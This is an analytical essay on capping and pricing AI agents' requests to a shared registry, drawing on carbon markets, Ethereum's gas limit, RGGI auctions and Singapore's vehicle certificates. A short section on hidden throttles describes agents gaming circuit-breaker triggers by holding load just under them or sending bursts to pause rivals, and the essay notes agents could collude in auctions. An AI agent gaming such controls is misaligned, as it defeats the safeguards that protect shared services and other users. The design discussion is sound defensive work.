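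### Catastrophic harm in climate models

Harms from AI agents can also accumulate. Each excess paper sent to arXiv's moderators adds to a backlog, and one bad week makes the backlog only a little longer. Research on carbon is more relevant to harms like this. Newell and Pizer, in *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty*, extended Weitzman's comparison to harms that build up, and found that for greenhouse gases a price yields several times the expected net benefit of a quantity limit.

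The usual objection was that warming beyond some threshold might set off a catastrophe. Pizer (2003), in *Climate Change Catastrophes*, tested this objection with a model of the world economy and climate that covered more than a thousand possible states of the world. In one version damage rose gently with temperature, while in another it was negligible below three degrees of warming and ruinous above four. For each, he searched for the best tax and the best permit scheme over fifty years.

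With gentle damage, the tax was worth $138 billion and the permits $20 billion. With catastrophic damage, each policy was worth more than $34 trillion, and the permits were worth a little over $600 billion more than the tax, a difference of less than 2 per cent. Permits were worth more than the tax only when Pizer made damage so steep that six degrees of warming would cost nearly half of world output, and never by more than 10 per cent.

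One reason is that averting a catastrophe is worth so much that the choice between policies that do so looks minor. The other is that permits limit emissions, but the catastrophe depends on temperature, and nobody knows exactly how much warming a given quantity of emissions will cause. To be safe, the regulator has to set the cap lower than it will usually need to be, which is wasteful in the same way as a high tax.

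This second explanation applies less to a cap on registry requests, which comes much closer to limiting the harm itself. It applies fully to a cap on computing, the unit that several of the 2026 proposals use. Computing is related to a flood of complaints roughly as emissions are related to temperature, so even a hard cap on computing can't guarantee that officials will cope.

Pizer's model also fixed each policy in advance for decades, but a registry could raise its charge the day after an outage. Weitzman noted that his comparison would no longer matter if a regulator could adjust its instrument continually and producers responded at once. So if outages are brief and do little damage, a charge that the regulator revises often may be good enough.

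Two later papers give other reasons to prefer caps. *Prices vs Quantities under Severe Uncertainty* (Hill, 2024) objects that the standard comparison assigns probabilities to different cost curves when the evidence often doesn't support any. Hill instead judges each policy by its worst expected result across all the probabilities that the evidence allows. If the evidence only places costs within certain bounds, the best permit scheme does at least as well as the best tax. If it also gives no specific information about the slope of marginal cost, permits do strictly better. That slope determines how much a charge changes activity, so a regulator that doesn't know it can't predict total activity under a tax.

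AI agents seem to fit Hill's description better than power stations do, because regulators have little record of what operators lose by cutting requests. However, his conclusion depends on a cautious rule, which a regulator needn't adopt if it is willing to act on its best guess and accept an occasional bad result.

Berreby, Wang and Wang (2021) modelled two economies sharing a pollutant that accumulates. In their model, a lasting change in costs also shifts the damage curve, and this shift matters as much as the slopes. They found that innovations that spread gradually generally favour quotas. Improvements in AI agents could also favour quotas if they raise demand for agent activity year after year, because an unchanged charge would let through more requests each year.

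### Safety margins

Even a hard cap on requests doesn't fully control the registry's load. Some requests take more work than the regulator's weights allow for, and others go uncounted. Suppose operators use all 90 million allowances every day, and the true load differs from the metered load by a random error with a standard deviation of 4 million requests. The registry fails when the error exceeds 10 million, or 2.5 standard deviations. If the errors follow a normal distribution, that happens on 0.62 per cent of days, or about two days a year.

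Lowering the cap to 86 million would reduce this to about one day in twelve years. It would also cost operators another $77,000 a day, or $28 million a year, when they want 120 million requests. The lower cap is worth having only if an outage costs more than about $13 million.

Better metering may be cheaper than a lower cap. If the regulator halved the error to 2 million requests, it could raise the cap to 95 million and still have two outages a year, and operators would save about $30 million annually. Metering error also weakens the case for a price ceiling, because on a day when the ceiling lets the metered total rise to exactly 100 million, the registry has an even chance of failing.

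The regulator may also be unsure where the threshold lies. Pizer argued that this uncertainty "smears" a sharp threshold into harm that rises gradually, which weakens the case for a cap. Suppose engineers think the registry's limit is equally likely to be anywhere between 90 and 110 million requests. Each additional million in that range then raises the chance of an outage by 5 percentage points. If an outage costs $500,000, each additional million adds $25,000 of expected harm, so a constant charge of $25,000 per million suits the range well.

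If an outage costs $5 million, the expected harm is $250,000 per million, many times what operators would pay even on a busy day. The regulator should then keep the total below 90 million, and a hard cap is again the surest way to do so. Uncertainty about the threshold therefore favors a charge only when the harm from crossing it is small. A registry can also reduce this uncertainty by testing its servers under load, whereas no such test is possible for the climate.

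### Ethereum's limit on computation

Ethereum already has a hard cap on machine activity. It is a large public network whose computers all run the same programs and keep a common record of the results. About every twelve seconds, they add a block of transactions to that record. Each operation in a transaction uses a fixed number of units called gas, and operations that burden the network more use more gas. Each block has a gas limit, and the computers reject any block that exceeds it, so nobody can go over the limit and pay a fine later.

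The network rations this space with a fee that adjusts automatically. If a block uses exactly half the gas limit, the basic fee per unit stays the same for the next block. The fee rises by 12.5 per cent after a full block and falls by the same percentage after an empty one. It doubles after about six full blocks in a row, which take a little over a minute, and it has no ceiling. Around the half-full target, this works much like the rising charge that Kaplow recommends, with a known price at each block. If users keep sending transactions despite the higher fee, the gas limit still caps how much each block can hold.

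Ethereum has a cap and a price but no trade in allowances. Users pay for gas as they use it, and unused space in a block is lost.

Validators, who propose and check blocks, set Ethereum's block gas limit by signalling. The limit rose from 45 million to 60 million on 25 November 2025, after more than half of them signalled approval, according to The Block's *Ethereum raises block gas limit to 60M*. The Ethereum Foundation (2026), which supports the network's development, described the change as part of a steady increase from 30 million. Developers have designed the next upgrade with a limit of 200 million in mind. Validators would raise the limit in steps, and only as the network's computers prove able to handle larger blocks, according to The Defiant, a cryptocurrency news site.

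A test of the higher limit was due on 26 October 2026, but the Ethereum Foundation's *Glamsterdam Hoodi Testnet Announcement* (2026) reported that it was postponed. In mid-November the limit was still 60 million. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Gas Proposals Could Affect About 200 Contract Categories* (2026) reported that developers were also reconsidering changes to how much gas some operations use, because reviewers had found about 200 categories of programs that the changes could affect. A regulator that weighted registry requests by workload would meet the same resistance whenever it revised the weights.

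Ethereum's experience supports a hard limit with a margin that shrinks as evidence accumulates. But enforcing a limit is easier for Ethereum than for most regulators, because its computers check every block before accepting it.

### Hidden throttles and a published cap

A service that can't check every request in advance needs protection against requests that arrive without allowances. Reid and colleagues at Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, recommend automatic circuit breakers. As total use of a shared resource crosses successive levels, the system would limit the rate of requests, slow them further and finally pause everything. They advise hiding the trigger levels from participants so that agents can't game them. If agents knew that the registry would throttle them at 97 million requests, they could hold the load just below that. An operator could also send a burst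 of requests to trigger a pause when a rival most needed the registry.

A market needs a published cap, because operators can't judge what an allowance is worth without knowing how many there are. If the regulator hid the cap, the price would depend on rumours, and officials who knew the number could profit from it. But the regulator can publish the cap and still hide the trigger, as long as the trigger is higher than the cap.

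When metering is imperfect, that arrangement might prevent operators from using allowances they had paid for. With a cap of 90 million and the same error of 4 million, a trigger at 95 million would trip on about 39 days a year, and one at 98 million on about eight. The regulator could limit the damage by turning away requests that lack allowances before any others, and by publishing how often it expects to throttle the rest.

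Agents might still discover a fixed trigger by sending more requests until responses slow. Drawing a new trigger each day from a published range would make this harder. Operators could also use the range to estimate the risk when they bid for allowances.

Reid and his co-authors separately advise organisations to set hard limits on each agent's action rate, total resource use and tool calls. These limits are compatible with a market because each operator sets them for its own agents. But like arXiv's limit per submitter, they don't cap the combined total.

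### Political pressure on the price

A hard cap lets the allowance price rise as high as necessary, and governments may not tolerate that. Italy's 2026 energy decree proposed to compensate certain gas-fired power plants for the cost of carbon allowances so that they would leave it out of their electricity market bids. Consumers would fund the compensation through a charge on their bills. The measure still depended on the European Commission's state aid review.

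*EU-ETS under attack* (Gonzalez-Ruiz, Rodriguez-Pardo and colleagues, 2026) simulated such a policy in a simplified Italian electricity system from 2025 to 2040. With little public support for green investment, the policy cut system costs by 15 per cent in the early years but only 8 per cent in the final ones. Emissions were 7 per cent higher at first and nearly double by the end, because companies had less reason to invest in renewable power and storage. With the most ambitious public support, emissions over the whole period rose by 8 per cent.

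These figures don't show Europe's cap failing, because the gas plants would still have to surrender allowances, and additional emissions in Italy would leave fewer for everyone else. The registry example shows why a government gains little by subsidising allowances under a hard cap. Suppose operators want to send 140 million requests, the price is 30 thousand dollars per million allowances, and the government refunds 12 thousand dollars for each million used. Every operator wants to send more, but there are still only 90 million allowances, so the price rises to 42 thousand dollars. Operators send no more requests than before, and the benefit of the refund goes to whoever held the allowances at the start.

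A government that wants to lower what operators pay must issue more allowances. Weitzman suggested that who controls the instrument may matter as much as the economics. If an executive agency set prices while the legislature set quantities, the price would be easier to adjust but more vulnerable to special interests. A cap that one official can raise overnight would be vulnerable to them too.

The threshold may help keep a registry's cap credible, since a minister who released 20 million extra allowances could face an outage the same day. Where harm builds up slowly, as in a moderators' backlog, it may go unnoticed for months. In either case, a small reserve could relieve some of the pressure to release more allowances. With a cap of 86 million and a reserve of 4 million, the regulator can sell extra allowances at a published price on busy days, and the metered load still can't exceed 90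 million.

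## Auctioning allowances or giving them away

On an ordinary day at the registry, allowances cost $18,000 per million requests, so the 90 million under the cap are worth $1,620,000. That is six times the $270,000 that operators lose by cutting back. This value goes to whoever holds the allowances first, and regulators have four main ways to decide who that should be.

### Four rules

Write Q for the cap, p for the price and aᵢ for the allowances that operator i receives free.

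In an auction, aᵢ = 0. Operators buy what they need, and the government collects pQ.

Under grandfathering, operator i receives aᵢ = Q·hᵢ/H allowances, where hᵢ is its activity in a past base period and H is the total for all operators. A, B and C each sent 40 million requests a day before the cap, so each receives 30 million allowances.

Under benchmarking, operator i receives aᵢ = b·yᵢ allowances, where yᵢ is its output and b is a standard rate per unit of output. To stay within the cap, the regulator must set b to Q/Y, where Q is the cap and Y is total output. Suppose the cap is 90 million and A's agents complete 5 million tasks a day, B's 10 million and C's 15 million. The rate is then three allowances per task, and the operators receive 15, 30 and 45 million. Benchmarking "with updating" means the regulator recalculates these amounts every period from recent output.

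With an equal share per person, each of N residents receives Q/N allowances, and operators have to buy them from the residents. If the country has 10 million residents, each gets nine allowances a day, together worth about 16 cents, or $59 a year.

The table assumes that operators can't influence their future allocations, so they send the same 22, 31 and 37 million requests under every rule. As before, net cost covers both the cuts and any allowances bought or sold.

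| Thousand dollars a day | Auction | Grandfathering | Benchmarking | Equal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowances received by A | 0 | 540 | 270 | 0 |
| Allowances received by B | 0 | 540 | 540 | 0 |
| Allowances received by C | 0 | 540 | 810 | 0 |
| Revenue to the government | 1,620 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Allowances received by residents | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,620 |
| Net cost to A | 558 | 18 | 288 | 558 |
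| Net cost to B | 639 | 99 | 99 | 639 |
| Net cost to C | 693 | 153 | −117 | 693 |

Under benchmarking, C makes money from the cap because its agents use fewer requests per task than the standard rate allows, while A does badly because its agents use more.

Sending nine allowances a day to 10 million people would be cumbersome. The government could instead auction the allowances and send everyone an equal payment. Sightline's *Nicely said* describes Peter Barnes's proposed "Sky Trust", which applies this idea to carbon.

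### Windfall profits

*Tradeable Carbon Permit Auctions* (Cramton and Kerr, 2002) argues that giving allowances away doesn't keep prices down for customers, because the cap itself raises the price. Suppose C sells property reports that take ten requests each. The allowances for one report are worth 18 cents whether C bought them or got them free, since C could sell them instead of using them. C will therefore want to add about 18 cents to its price either way, and if it got the allowances free, it keeps the extra money.

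Cramton and Kerr compare the allocation of allowances with that of American mobile telephone licences. In the 1980s the government gave licences away, and prices for mobile service stayed high because only two companies could operate in each market. Prices fell after the government auctioned more licences and the buyers began to compete.

Europe's carbon market tested free allocation on a larger scale. From 2005 to 2012, its rules required governments to give away the vast majority of allowances. Sijm, Neuhoff and Chen (2006) estimated in *CO2 Cost Pass-Through and Windfall Profits in the Power Sector* that power companies in Germany and the Netherlands passed on 60 to 100 per cent of the value of their allowances in electricity prices and made substantial windfall profits. Criticism of free allocation led the European Commission to propose auctions for the power sector from 2013, according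 to Burtraw, Goeree and colleagues (2009) in *Collusion in Auctions for Emission Permits*.

The American sulphur programme also gave away nearly all its allowances, but it gave them to electric utilities whose prices regulators controlled. Cramton and Kerr note that regulators expected these utilities to pass the value on to customers through lower bills. Most firms that run AI agents set their prices without such regulation, so the European case is the better guide.

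A regulator that only wants to compensate operators may need to give away far less than the whole cap. If customers bear the full 1.8 cents per request, operators lose at most the $270,000 cost of cutting back, which 15 million free allowances would cover. For carbon, Cramton and Kerr cite estimates that the American coal industry's losses would equal 4.3 per cent of potential auction revenue, and the oil and gas industry's 15 per cent. But if foreign competition keeps operators from raising prices at all, an auction costs them $1,890,000 a day, and even giving them every allowance free wouldn't fully compensate them.

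### The case for auctions

Cramton and Kerr favour auctions mainly because a government can use the revenue to cut other taxes. Taxes on work and investment discourage both, and Cramton and Kerr cite an estimate that each extra dollar raised from these taxes costs society $1.30. By that estimate, if the registry's $1,620,000 replaced such taxes, society would gain about $486,000 a day, more than the operators lose by cutting back. They also cite an estimate that cutting carbon emissions by 10 per cent would cost over three times as much with free allowances as with auctioned ones.

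A cap still has an economic cost. Cramton and Kerr acknowledge that a cap that raises prices also lowers what wages can buy, which makes existing taxes on work more damaging. The gain also depends on the government cutting taxes, and they mention preliminary evidence that more efficient tax systems are associated with larger governments.

A registry could also spend the auction revenue on more servers, whereas a government selling carbon allowances can't add capacity to the atmosphere. If serving another million requests a day costs less than the $18,000 a day that allowances for them would sell for, the registry should expand and the regulator should raise the cap.

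Auctions also give the industry as a whole more to gain from innovation. Suppose operators find a way to reuse earlier answers, which halves the cost of every cut. The allowance price falls to $9,000 per million and the cost of the cuts to $135,000 a day. Under grandfathering, the three operators together save $135,000 a day, because the lower allowance price only shifts money from operators that sell allowances to those that buy them. With an auction they save $945,000 a day, since they also pay the government half as much for allowances. Cramton and Kerr add that this advantage depends on who owns the allowances when the innovation arrives. If operators had bought them years ahead, they would gain no more than under grandfathering.

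Finally, giving allowances away encourages operators to lobby for a larger share. The registry's allowances are worth $591 million a year, and operators could spend much of that on lobbying. The rules for sharing out American sulphur allowances took a long time to negotiate and included many exemptions and special provisions. Cramton and Kerr warn that firms may even delay investments, hoping that high costs will win them more allowances. Lawmakers can fight over auction revenue too, but at least they have to do so in the public budget.

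### The case for free allocation

The best argument for giving allowances away is that otherwise there may be no cap. Cramton and Kerr, who think the economic case for auctions is overwhelming, concede that a law usually needs the support of the industry it regulates, and that vested interests had always won in the past. The firms that would pay know exactly what they stand to lose, while the benefits of using auction revenue to lower taxes are spread thinly over everyone else. Cramton and Kerr thought auctions had a better chance in fast-growing industries, where many powerful firms are newcomers that would receive few free allowances if these were based on past activity. The AI agent industry may fit this description.

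Auctions are now common but far from universal. ICAP (2026), a forum of governments with carbon markets, counts 41 emissions trading systems, covering 26 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. The main ones differ widely:

- The European Union still combines auctions with free allocation based on benchmarks, according to the World Bank's *EU ETS*. The EU's emissions trading directive sets the auctioned share at 57 per cent from 2021.
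- China's national market gave away all its allowances when the OECD's *Developments in carbon pricing in 2024 and 2025* appeared, though its regulations provide for auctions later.
- South Korea began a new phase in 2026 with more auctioning, particularly in electricity.
- The northeastern American states that formed the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI), a carbon market for power stations, decided at the start to auction close to 90 per cent.

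The other argument is that operators may move abroad, and take the harmful activity with them, if they face costs that their foreign rivals don't. How serious this risk is for AI agents depends on the unit of activity being capped. An operator that moves its servers overseas still needs allowances to send requests to the registry, because the registry counts requests when they arrive. A cap on computing would be much easier to escape, since an agent can often run in another country and do the same work.

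Grandfathering does little to prevent this, because an operator that receives allowances for its past activity can sell them and leave. To keep operators in the country, the regulator has to tie free allowances to their continued activity there. Europe instead charges for the carbon content of certain imports, which has prompted established markets to reconsider free allocation in the long term, according to ICAP. An equivalent charge for agents would have to cover work done by computers abroad, which is harder to inspect than a shipment of steel.

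### How allocation can change behaviour

Montgomery's theorem implies that the initial allocation affects only who gains and who loses. Robert Hahn and Robert Stavins call this the "independence property" in *The Effect of Allowance Allocations on Cap-and-Trade System Performance* (2011). They list several reasons why it can fail. Trading may be costly, so that allowances stay with the firms that first received them. Some firms may have market power, be unsure of future prices, face different regulations or not minimise their costs. The allocation may also depend on what firms do later. Hahn and Stavins found support for the property in some, but not all, of the actual programmes they examined.

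Regulators have the most control over the last of these. Suppose each request an operator sends today earns it s free allowances in the next period, and a dollar then is worth δ dollars now. If the price stays the same, the real cost of a request is

p − δsp = p(1 − δs).

With daily periods, δ is practically 1. If s is one half, an operator pays 1.8 cents for an allowance and gets back 0.9 cents' worth the next day. It therefore acts as if the price were half as high, so updating in effect subsidizes activity.

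Under a hard cap the subsidy can't increase the total number of requests. If every operator receives it, they all try to send more, and the price rises to $36,000 per million. Each then faces a net price of $18,000 and sends as many requests as it would have without updating.

The subsidy does harm when only some operators receive it. Suppose the regulator updates A's allocation alone, because A competes with foreign firms. The price settles at about $25,700, but A acts as if it were half that. A cuts 12.9 million requests instead of 18 million, even though it can cut most cheaply, and B and C have to make up the difference. The combined cost of the cuts rises from $270,000 to $303,000 a day.

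Updating based on output causes a different distortion. An operator still saves the full price of each request it cuts from a task. But if a task takes three requests and earns three allowances for tomorrow, completing it costs almost nothing in allowances. Operators will therefore trim requests from each task even when dropping the least useful tasks would be cheaper. Cramton and Kerr likewise note that allocating permits by current output makes the cuts inefficient. Agents could also split one job into ten small tasks to earn more allowances, so the regulator would need a definition of output that is hard to inflate.

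Grandfathering avoids these problems only if the base period is already over. Suppose the regulator announces that next year's allowances will go to operators in proportion to the requests they send this June. At the normal rate, operators would send 3.6 billion requests that month, and each request would earn one fortieth of an allowance a day, or about nine over the year, together worth 16 cents. Sending a request costs far less than that, so a small operator would profit from sending requests it didn't need.

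Operators would add requests until the reward no longer covered the cost. If each request costs a tenth of a cent, operators could send up to 591 billion in June before the cost exceeded the $591 million prize. That is about 20 billion a day, more than 200 times what the registry can serve. The plan is meant to prevent an overload, but at that volume it would cause one. To get a bigger baseline, a factory would have to burn more fuel and find a use for the extra output, but an operator can start more agents within minutes.

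The regulator can prevent this by setting the baseline from records that date from before anyone expected a cap. But in a fast-growing industry, old records favour firms that were large a year or two ago, unless the regulator sets some allowances aside for newcomers. The regulator would also have to convince operators that it won't reset the baseline later, whereas an auction needs no baseline.

### How to run the auction

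In a uniform-price sealed-bid auction, each operator privately submits a schedule of how many allowances it would buy at each price. The regulator adds up the schedules, finds the price at which demand equals the number on sale, and charges every winner that price. If the registry's operators bid honestly, then at a price of p thousand dollars per million, A asks for 40 − p million allowances, B for 40 − p/2 million and C for 40 − p/6 million. These requests add up to 90 million when p is 18, so the auction directly produces the allocation the operators would otherwise reach by trading.

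Winners in a pay-as-bid auction pay what they bid, so each tries to bid just above the price it expects others to set. That puts small bidders at a disadvantage, as they may be less able to predict that price. In a clock auction, the regulator announces a low price and operators state how many allowances they want. If the total exceeds the number on offer, the regulator raises the price and operators bid again, but none may ask for more than it did in the previous round.

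Cramton and Kerr preferred a clock auction because bidders learn about the allowances' value as the price rises. They assumed that no bidder could affect the price much, since the largest of the roughly 1,700 buyers in the carbon market they considered would need only 5.6 per cent of the allowances. The economists who advised RGGI worried more about collusion.

Burtraw and colleagues tested all three formats on 324 people, mostly in groups of six. Each played a firm that needed permits to produce goods, and kept some of the profit. Half needed one permit for each unit of capacity, like gas-fired power stations, and half needed two, like coal-fired ones. In the first sessions, with twelve bidders who couldn't communicate, the formats did about equally well. The researchers then made collusion easier by cutting each group to six, holding twelve auctions in a row, keeping each firm's costs constant,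 and letting participants save permits and trade them after each auction. In some sessions, bidders could also discuss their plans by chat.

When participants could chat, the average price was $2.29 in clock auctions, $2.77 in uniform-price auctions and $2.83 in pay-as-bid auctions. The competitive price was slightly above $3.50, and the lowest price the rules allowed was $2.00. Of the 72 clock auctions, 38 per cent ended at that minimum. Clock auctions also raised less money than the other two formats when nobody could chat. Participants in a clock auction only had to agree to ask for fewer permits, whereas those in a sealed-bid auction also had to agree on prices.

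Even with collusion, the permits mostly ended up with the firms that valued them most. Holt, Shobe and colleagues (2008), in *Auction Design for Selling CO2 Emissions Allowances*, found that after bidders colluded in a clock auction, permits traded at close to the competitive price. Collusion mainly cost the seller revenue, so a government that needs the money should care about it, but one that only wants to protect the registry has less reason to.

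Holt and colleagues also tested the main argument for the clock by raising the value of permits halfway through a series of auctions without telling the bidders. Announcing total demand after every round didn't help clock prices follow the change, because some bidders used the information to stop the clock early. Holt and colleagues cite a real example from an Austrian auction of mobile frequencies in 2000. Telekom Austria said publicly beforehand that it would be satisfied with two of the twelve blocks if its five rivals behaved similarly, and bidding ended after a couple of rounds with each company winning two.

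The experiments used undergraduates, who may collude differently from firms that face prosecution for it. Still, the results support sealed bids when the same few operators bid against each other repeatedly, as they would at a registry. Agents could complete a clock auction in seconds, which would resolve the old complaint that these auctions are slow, but they could also signal to each other in every round.

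RGGI's *Design Elements for Regional Allowance Auctions under the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative* (2008) provided for quarterly sealed-bid, uniform-price auctions with an independent monitor, and kept the option of switching to an ascending-price format later. The European Union also uses sealed bids and a uniform price, partly to limit market abuse, according to the text of its auction rules published by Lexaris.

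RGGI's rules also set a reserve price, and RGGI sells no allowances below it. In the first auction the reserve price was $1.86 per allowance, 80 per cent of the price consultants had predicted. A reserve price limits what bidders can gain by colluding. Without one, A, B and C could each ask for only 30 million allowances and pay nothing. With a reserve price of $12,000 per million, they would pay at least $1,080,000 for the full 90 million.

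The protection weakens if the market price rises far above the reserve. In September 2025 RGGI's reserve price was $2.62, but its allowances sold for $22.25 (RGGI, 2025). By June 2026 the price had reached $35.00 (RGGI, *Auction 72 Market Monitor Report*, 2026). To address this problem, the 2008 rules allowed a reserve of 80 per cent of the current market price if the states judged their data reliable enough.

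A purchase limit restricts how much one bidder can buy. RGGI set it at 25 per cent of each auction and applied it to a company and its affiliates together, so that a firm could not evade it by bidding through subsidiaries. The same limit would not work for a registry with three operators. Together they could buy at most 67.5 million of the 90 million allowances, and the rest would go unsold or be bought by outsiders, who could resell them to B and C at a profit.

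### Equal budgets for users' agents

An auction gives allowances to whoever will pay most, which favours people with more money. To avoid this, *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests giving every user the same amount of a special currency. Users' AI assistants would bid with it for shared resources such as computing power, access to data or priority in a queue.

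The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who proposed judging such an auction by an "envy test". The auction passes if nobody prefers another person's purchases and leftover currency to their own. For example, one user might spend everything on fast registry searches and another on computing, and neither would want to swap.

If everyone gets an equal share of allowances to sell for money, a resident receives 16 cents a day, but a wealthy firm can still buy all 90 million requests. If everyone instead gets an equal budget in a separate currency, the firm's owner has no more to bid with than anyone else. This equality disappears if people can freely exchange the currency for dollars, and Tomašev and colleagues say such exchanges would need regulation. It is also unclear what budget a company like C should get, since it serves thousands of customers and is not a person.

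Tomašev and colleagues point out that equal budgets don't guarantee equal results. A more capable agent may bid more cleverly or get more out of what it buys, and they cite preliminary research in which stronger AI models negotiated better deals for their users. People who have no agent, or don't want one to bid for them, could still sell an equal share of allowances for $59 a year, but they would get nothing from a currency that only agents can spend.

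## Entry by new operators and new agents

A fixed cap has no spare room for newcomers. When another operator arrives, the existing ones have to send fewer requests. Suppose operator D joins A, B and C at the registry. It also wants to send 40 million requests a day, and cutting the q-th million costs it about 3q thousand dollars. The four operators now want 160 million requests, so under the same cap of 90 million they must cut 70 million instead of 30 million:

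p + p/2 + p/6 + p/3 = 70, which gives p = 35.

The price of allowances nearly doubles, from $18,000 to $35,000 per million. The table assumes that A, B and C still receive 30 million free allowances each and that D receives none.

| | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent before D arrives (millions) | 22 | 31 | 37 | | 90 |
| Requests sent afterwards (millions) | 5 | 22.5 | 34.2 | 28.3 | 90 |
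| Allowances traded afterwards (millions) | sells 25 | sells 7.5 | buys 4.2 | buys 28.3 | |
| Net cost before D arrives (thousand dollars) | 18 | 99 | 153 | | 270 |
| Net cost afterwards (thousand dollars) | −263 | 44 | 248 | 1,196 | 1,225 |

D pays the incumbents about $990,000 a day. Each incumbent's free allowances rise in value from $540,000 to $1,050,000. A does best because it gives up most of its requests and earns its income from selling allowances. C loses because it has to buy allowances at the higher price. The incumbents' combined net cost still falls from $270,000 a day to $29,000.

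If the regulator auctioned the allowances instead, D's arrival would raise the incumbents' combined cost from $1,890,000 to about $3,180,000. Incumbents therefore have more reason to lobby against newcomers when they buy their allowances than when they get them free.

New agents affect the allowance price in the same way as new operators. If A starts another thousand agents with 40 million requests to send, the price rises just as it would if a new firm with the same costs had started them. A needs allowances for what the agents do, but no separate permission to run them.

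### Paying for what others got free

One complaint about this arrangement is that it's unfair for D to have to buy allowances that A, B and C received for free. This doesn't make the use of the registry less efficient, because by Montgomery's theorem each of the four would send just as many requests if the regulator gave D a free share and reduced the others' shares to match.

A different complaint, about efficiency, is that D may be unable to buy allowances at any price. Holders might not bother to offer them, might save them for their own growth, or might refuse to sell to keep a rival out. D's 28.3 million requests are worth about $2.2 million a day to it, while the incumbents lose only about $750,000 a day by making room for them. If D can't enter the market, the difference of $1,445,000 a day is lost, less D's other setup costs.

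When credit is tight, the initial allocation of allowances affects who uses the registry, so the unfairness to D is also inefficient. Suppose lenders will finance only $240,000 of allowances a day. D then buys 10 million at a price of $24,000 per million. Another million would be worth $90,000 to D and only $24,000 to any of the incumbents, but D can't borrow the money to buy it. Compared with a market in which D could borrow freely, operators lose $605,000 a day. If D had received 30 million free allowances, it would have needed no loan.

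Selling allowances for short periods would also help D, and would cost less than giving it a free share. How much D must borrow depends on how long an allowance lasts and when D has to pay for it. D needs less than $1 million to buy one day's allowances, but $362 million to buy a year's supply in advance. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, a permanent right to send the same number of requests each day would cost about $7.2 billion.

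### Reserves for new entrants

Regulators can also hold back part of the cap and give it to newcomers free. For 2013 to 2020, the European Union's carbon market set aside 480.2 million allowances for new installations and existing ones that increased their capacity. By January 2017, halfway through the period, it had committed only 114.1 million, to 527 installations, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes status update for New Entrants' Reserve* (2017).

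The next reserve opened in 2021 with 331.3 million allowances, some of them left over from the previous period. It also absorbs changes in free allocation at existing plants, which occur when a plant's output rises or falls by at least 15 per cent, according to the European Commission's *The functioning of the European carbon market in 2024* (2025). The pandemic and the energy crisis reduced output in some industries, and free allocation for 2021 to 2025 was 171.5 million allowances below plan. Sandbag, a climate think tank, reports in *EU ETS review* (2026) that the reserve had grown to 486 million allowances by the start of 2026.

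Sandbag expects the unused allowances to reach the market eventually. The European Commission has since proposed using 400 million allowances to finance an "Investment Booster", a fund of about €30 billion for companies that invest early in cutting emissions, according to its *Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review* (2026). Some of these allowances would come from the new entrants' reserve, according to unnamed sources quoted in Energy Connects' *EU Designs €30 Billion Carbon Market Tool to Avoid Permit Deluge*.

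Europe's reserves lasted because heavy industry grows slowly or shrinks, but a registry's reserve might run out. Suppose the regulator holds back 9 million allowances, a tenth of the cap, and gives newcomers three allowances for every four requests they want to send, the same rate incumbents got. The reserve would then cover newcomers who want to send 12 million requests in total, but D alone wants to send 40 million.

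Even if newcomers were small, growth would soon exhaust the reserve. If they added 2 per cent a year to the original 120 million requests, the reserve would last almost five years. If demand doubled in two years, as submissions to arXiv roughly did, it would last about 100 days, and if demand doubled every year, about 50 days. At that fastest rate, a reserve three times as large would last only about 138 days and would leave just 63 million allowances for the incumbents.

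A reserve of free allowances also rewards operators for appearing new. An operator can register a subsidiary and move some of its agents there to collect free allowances, whereas a steelmaker wouldn't build a second plant just for that purpose. Europe's method of tracking growth would also be too slow. It compares a plant's initial output with an average of the previous two years, so the full effect of a change reaches the allocation two years late.

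### Singapore's vehicle certificates

If allowances expire and the regulator sells them again, newcomers and incumbents can compete for them on similar terms. Singapore limits its vehicles this way. Before registering one, a buyer must win a Certificate of Entitlement, which lasts ten years, at one of the auctions that the Land Transport Authority (LTA) holds twice a month. The number on sale each quarter is

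a quarter of the past year's deregistrations + permitted growth + adjustments.

For May to July 2026 this came to 16,729 + 95 + 2,228 = 19,052 certificates, according to LTA's *Monthly COE Quota for May 2026 to July 2026* (2026), for a country with 963,391 vehicles. Growth added only 95 because LTA allows no growth for cars and motorcycles, and 0.25 per cent a year for goods vehicles and buses. The general rate was 0.5 per cent until early 2015, then 0.25 per cent until early 2018, according to SGBikemart's *Zero vehicle growth rate from February 2018*.

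Newcomers therefore depend almost entirely on other people giving up their vehicles, and the number who do varies a lot. LTA's *Certificate of Entitlement Quota for November 2021 to January 2022* (2021) gives a quota of 10,590 certificates. Wong (2026) reports in *COE quota* that the figure for the same months five years later is 19,298, although permitted growth was just as low. To smooth these swings, LTA now averages deregistrations over a year, instead of counting only the previous three months as it did in 2021, and releases some certificates early from a future peak.

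The price of a certificate for a mainstream car reached a record S$139,001 in early November 2026, then fell to S$130,100 at the next auction (Wong 2026, *Mainstream cars see biggest drop for 2026 as record premium kills sales*). Certificates for luxury cars, which have their own quota, sold for less, at S$125,600. The timing of auctions also affects the price. In July, dealers had three weeks between auctions instead of the usual two, and the extra week to find customers helped push the price to S$129,000, a record at the time (Wong 2026, *Record Cat A COE*).

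When a certificate expires, the incumbent owner can renew it without bidding by paying the average price of the previous three months. Owners who renew don't deregister their vehicles, so they add nothing to the next quota. Renewal guarantees them a place at roughly the market price, while newcomers have to outbid others for the remaining certificates. Newcomers also can't buy a car certificate directly from a holder, because LTA doesn't allow transfers in the car categories.

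A registry could copy the expiry but use a shorter life than ten years. If rights to send requests lasted ten years and expired evenly, 9 million of the 90 million would come up for sale each year, and D would need more than three years to collect the 28.3 million it wants, even if it won every auction. With a one-year life, it would need about four months. If rights lasted only a day, the regulator would auction all 90 million every day, and D could start at full size the next day. Long rights make sense for someone buying a car or a power station, but operators can move agents to other work quickly, so they lose less from short rights.

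### New York's taxi medallions

New York City licenses yellow cabs with medallions, small metal plates that owners can keep indefinitely or sell. Because the city limits their number, a driver who wants one usually has to buy it from a current owner. The average price peaked at $1.32 million in 2014, according to Daus's *Rising Medallions Could Be Good News for All NYC Transportation*.

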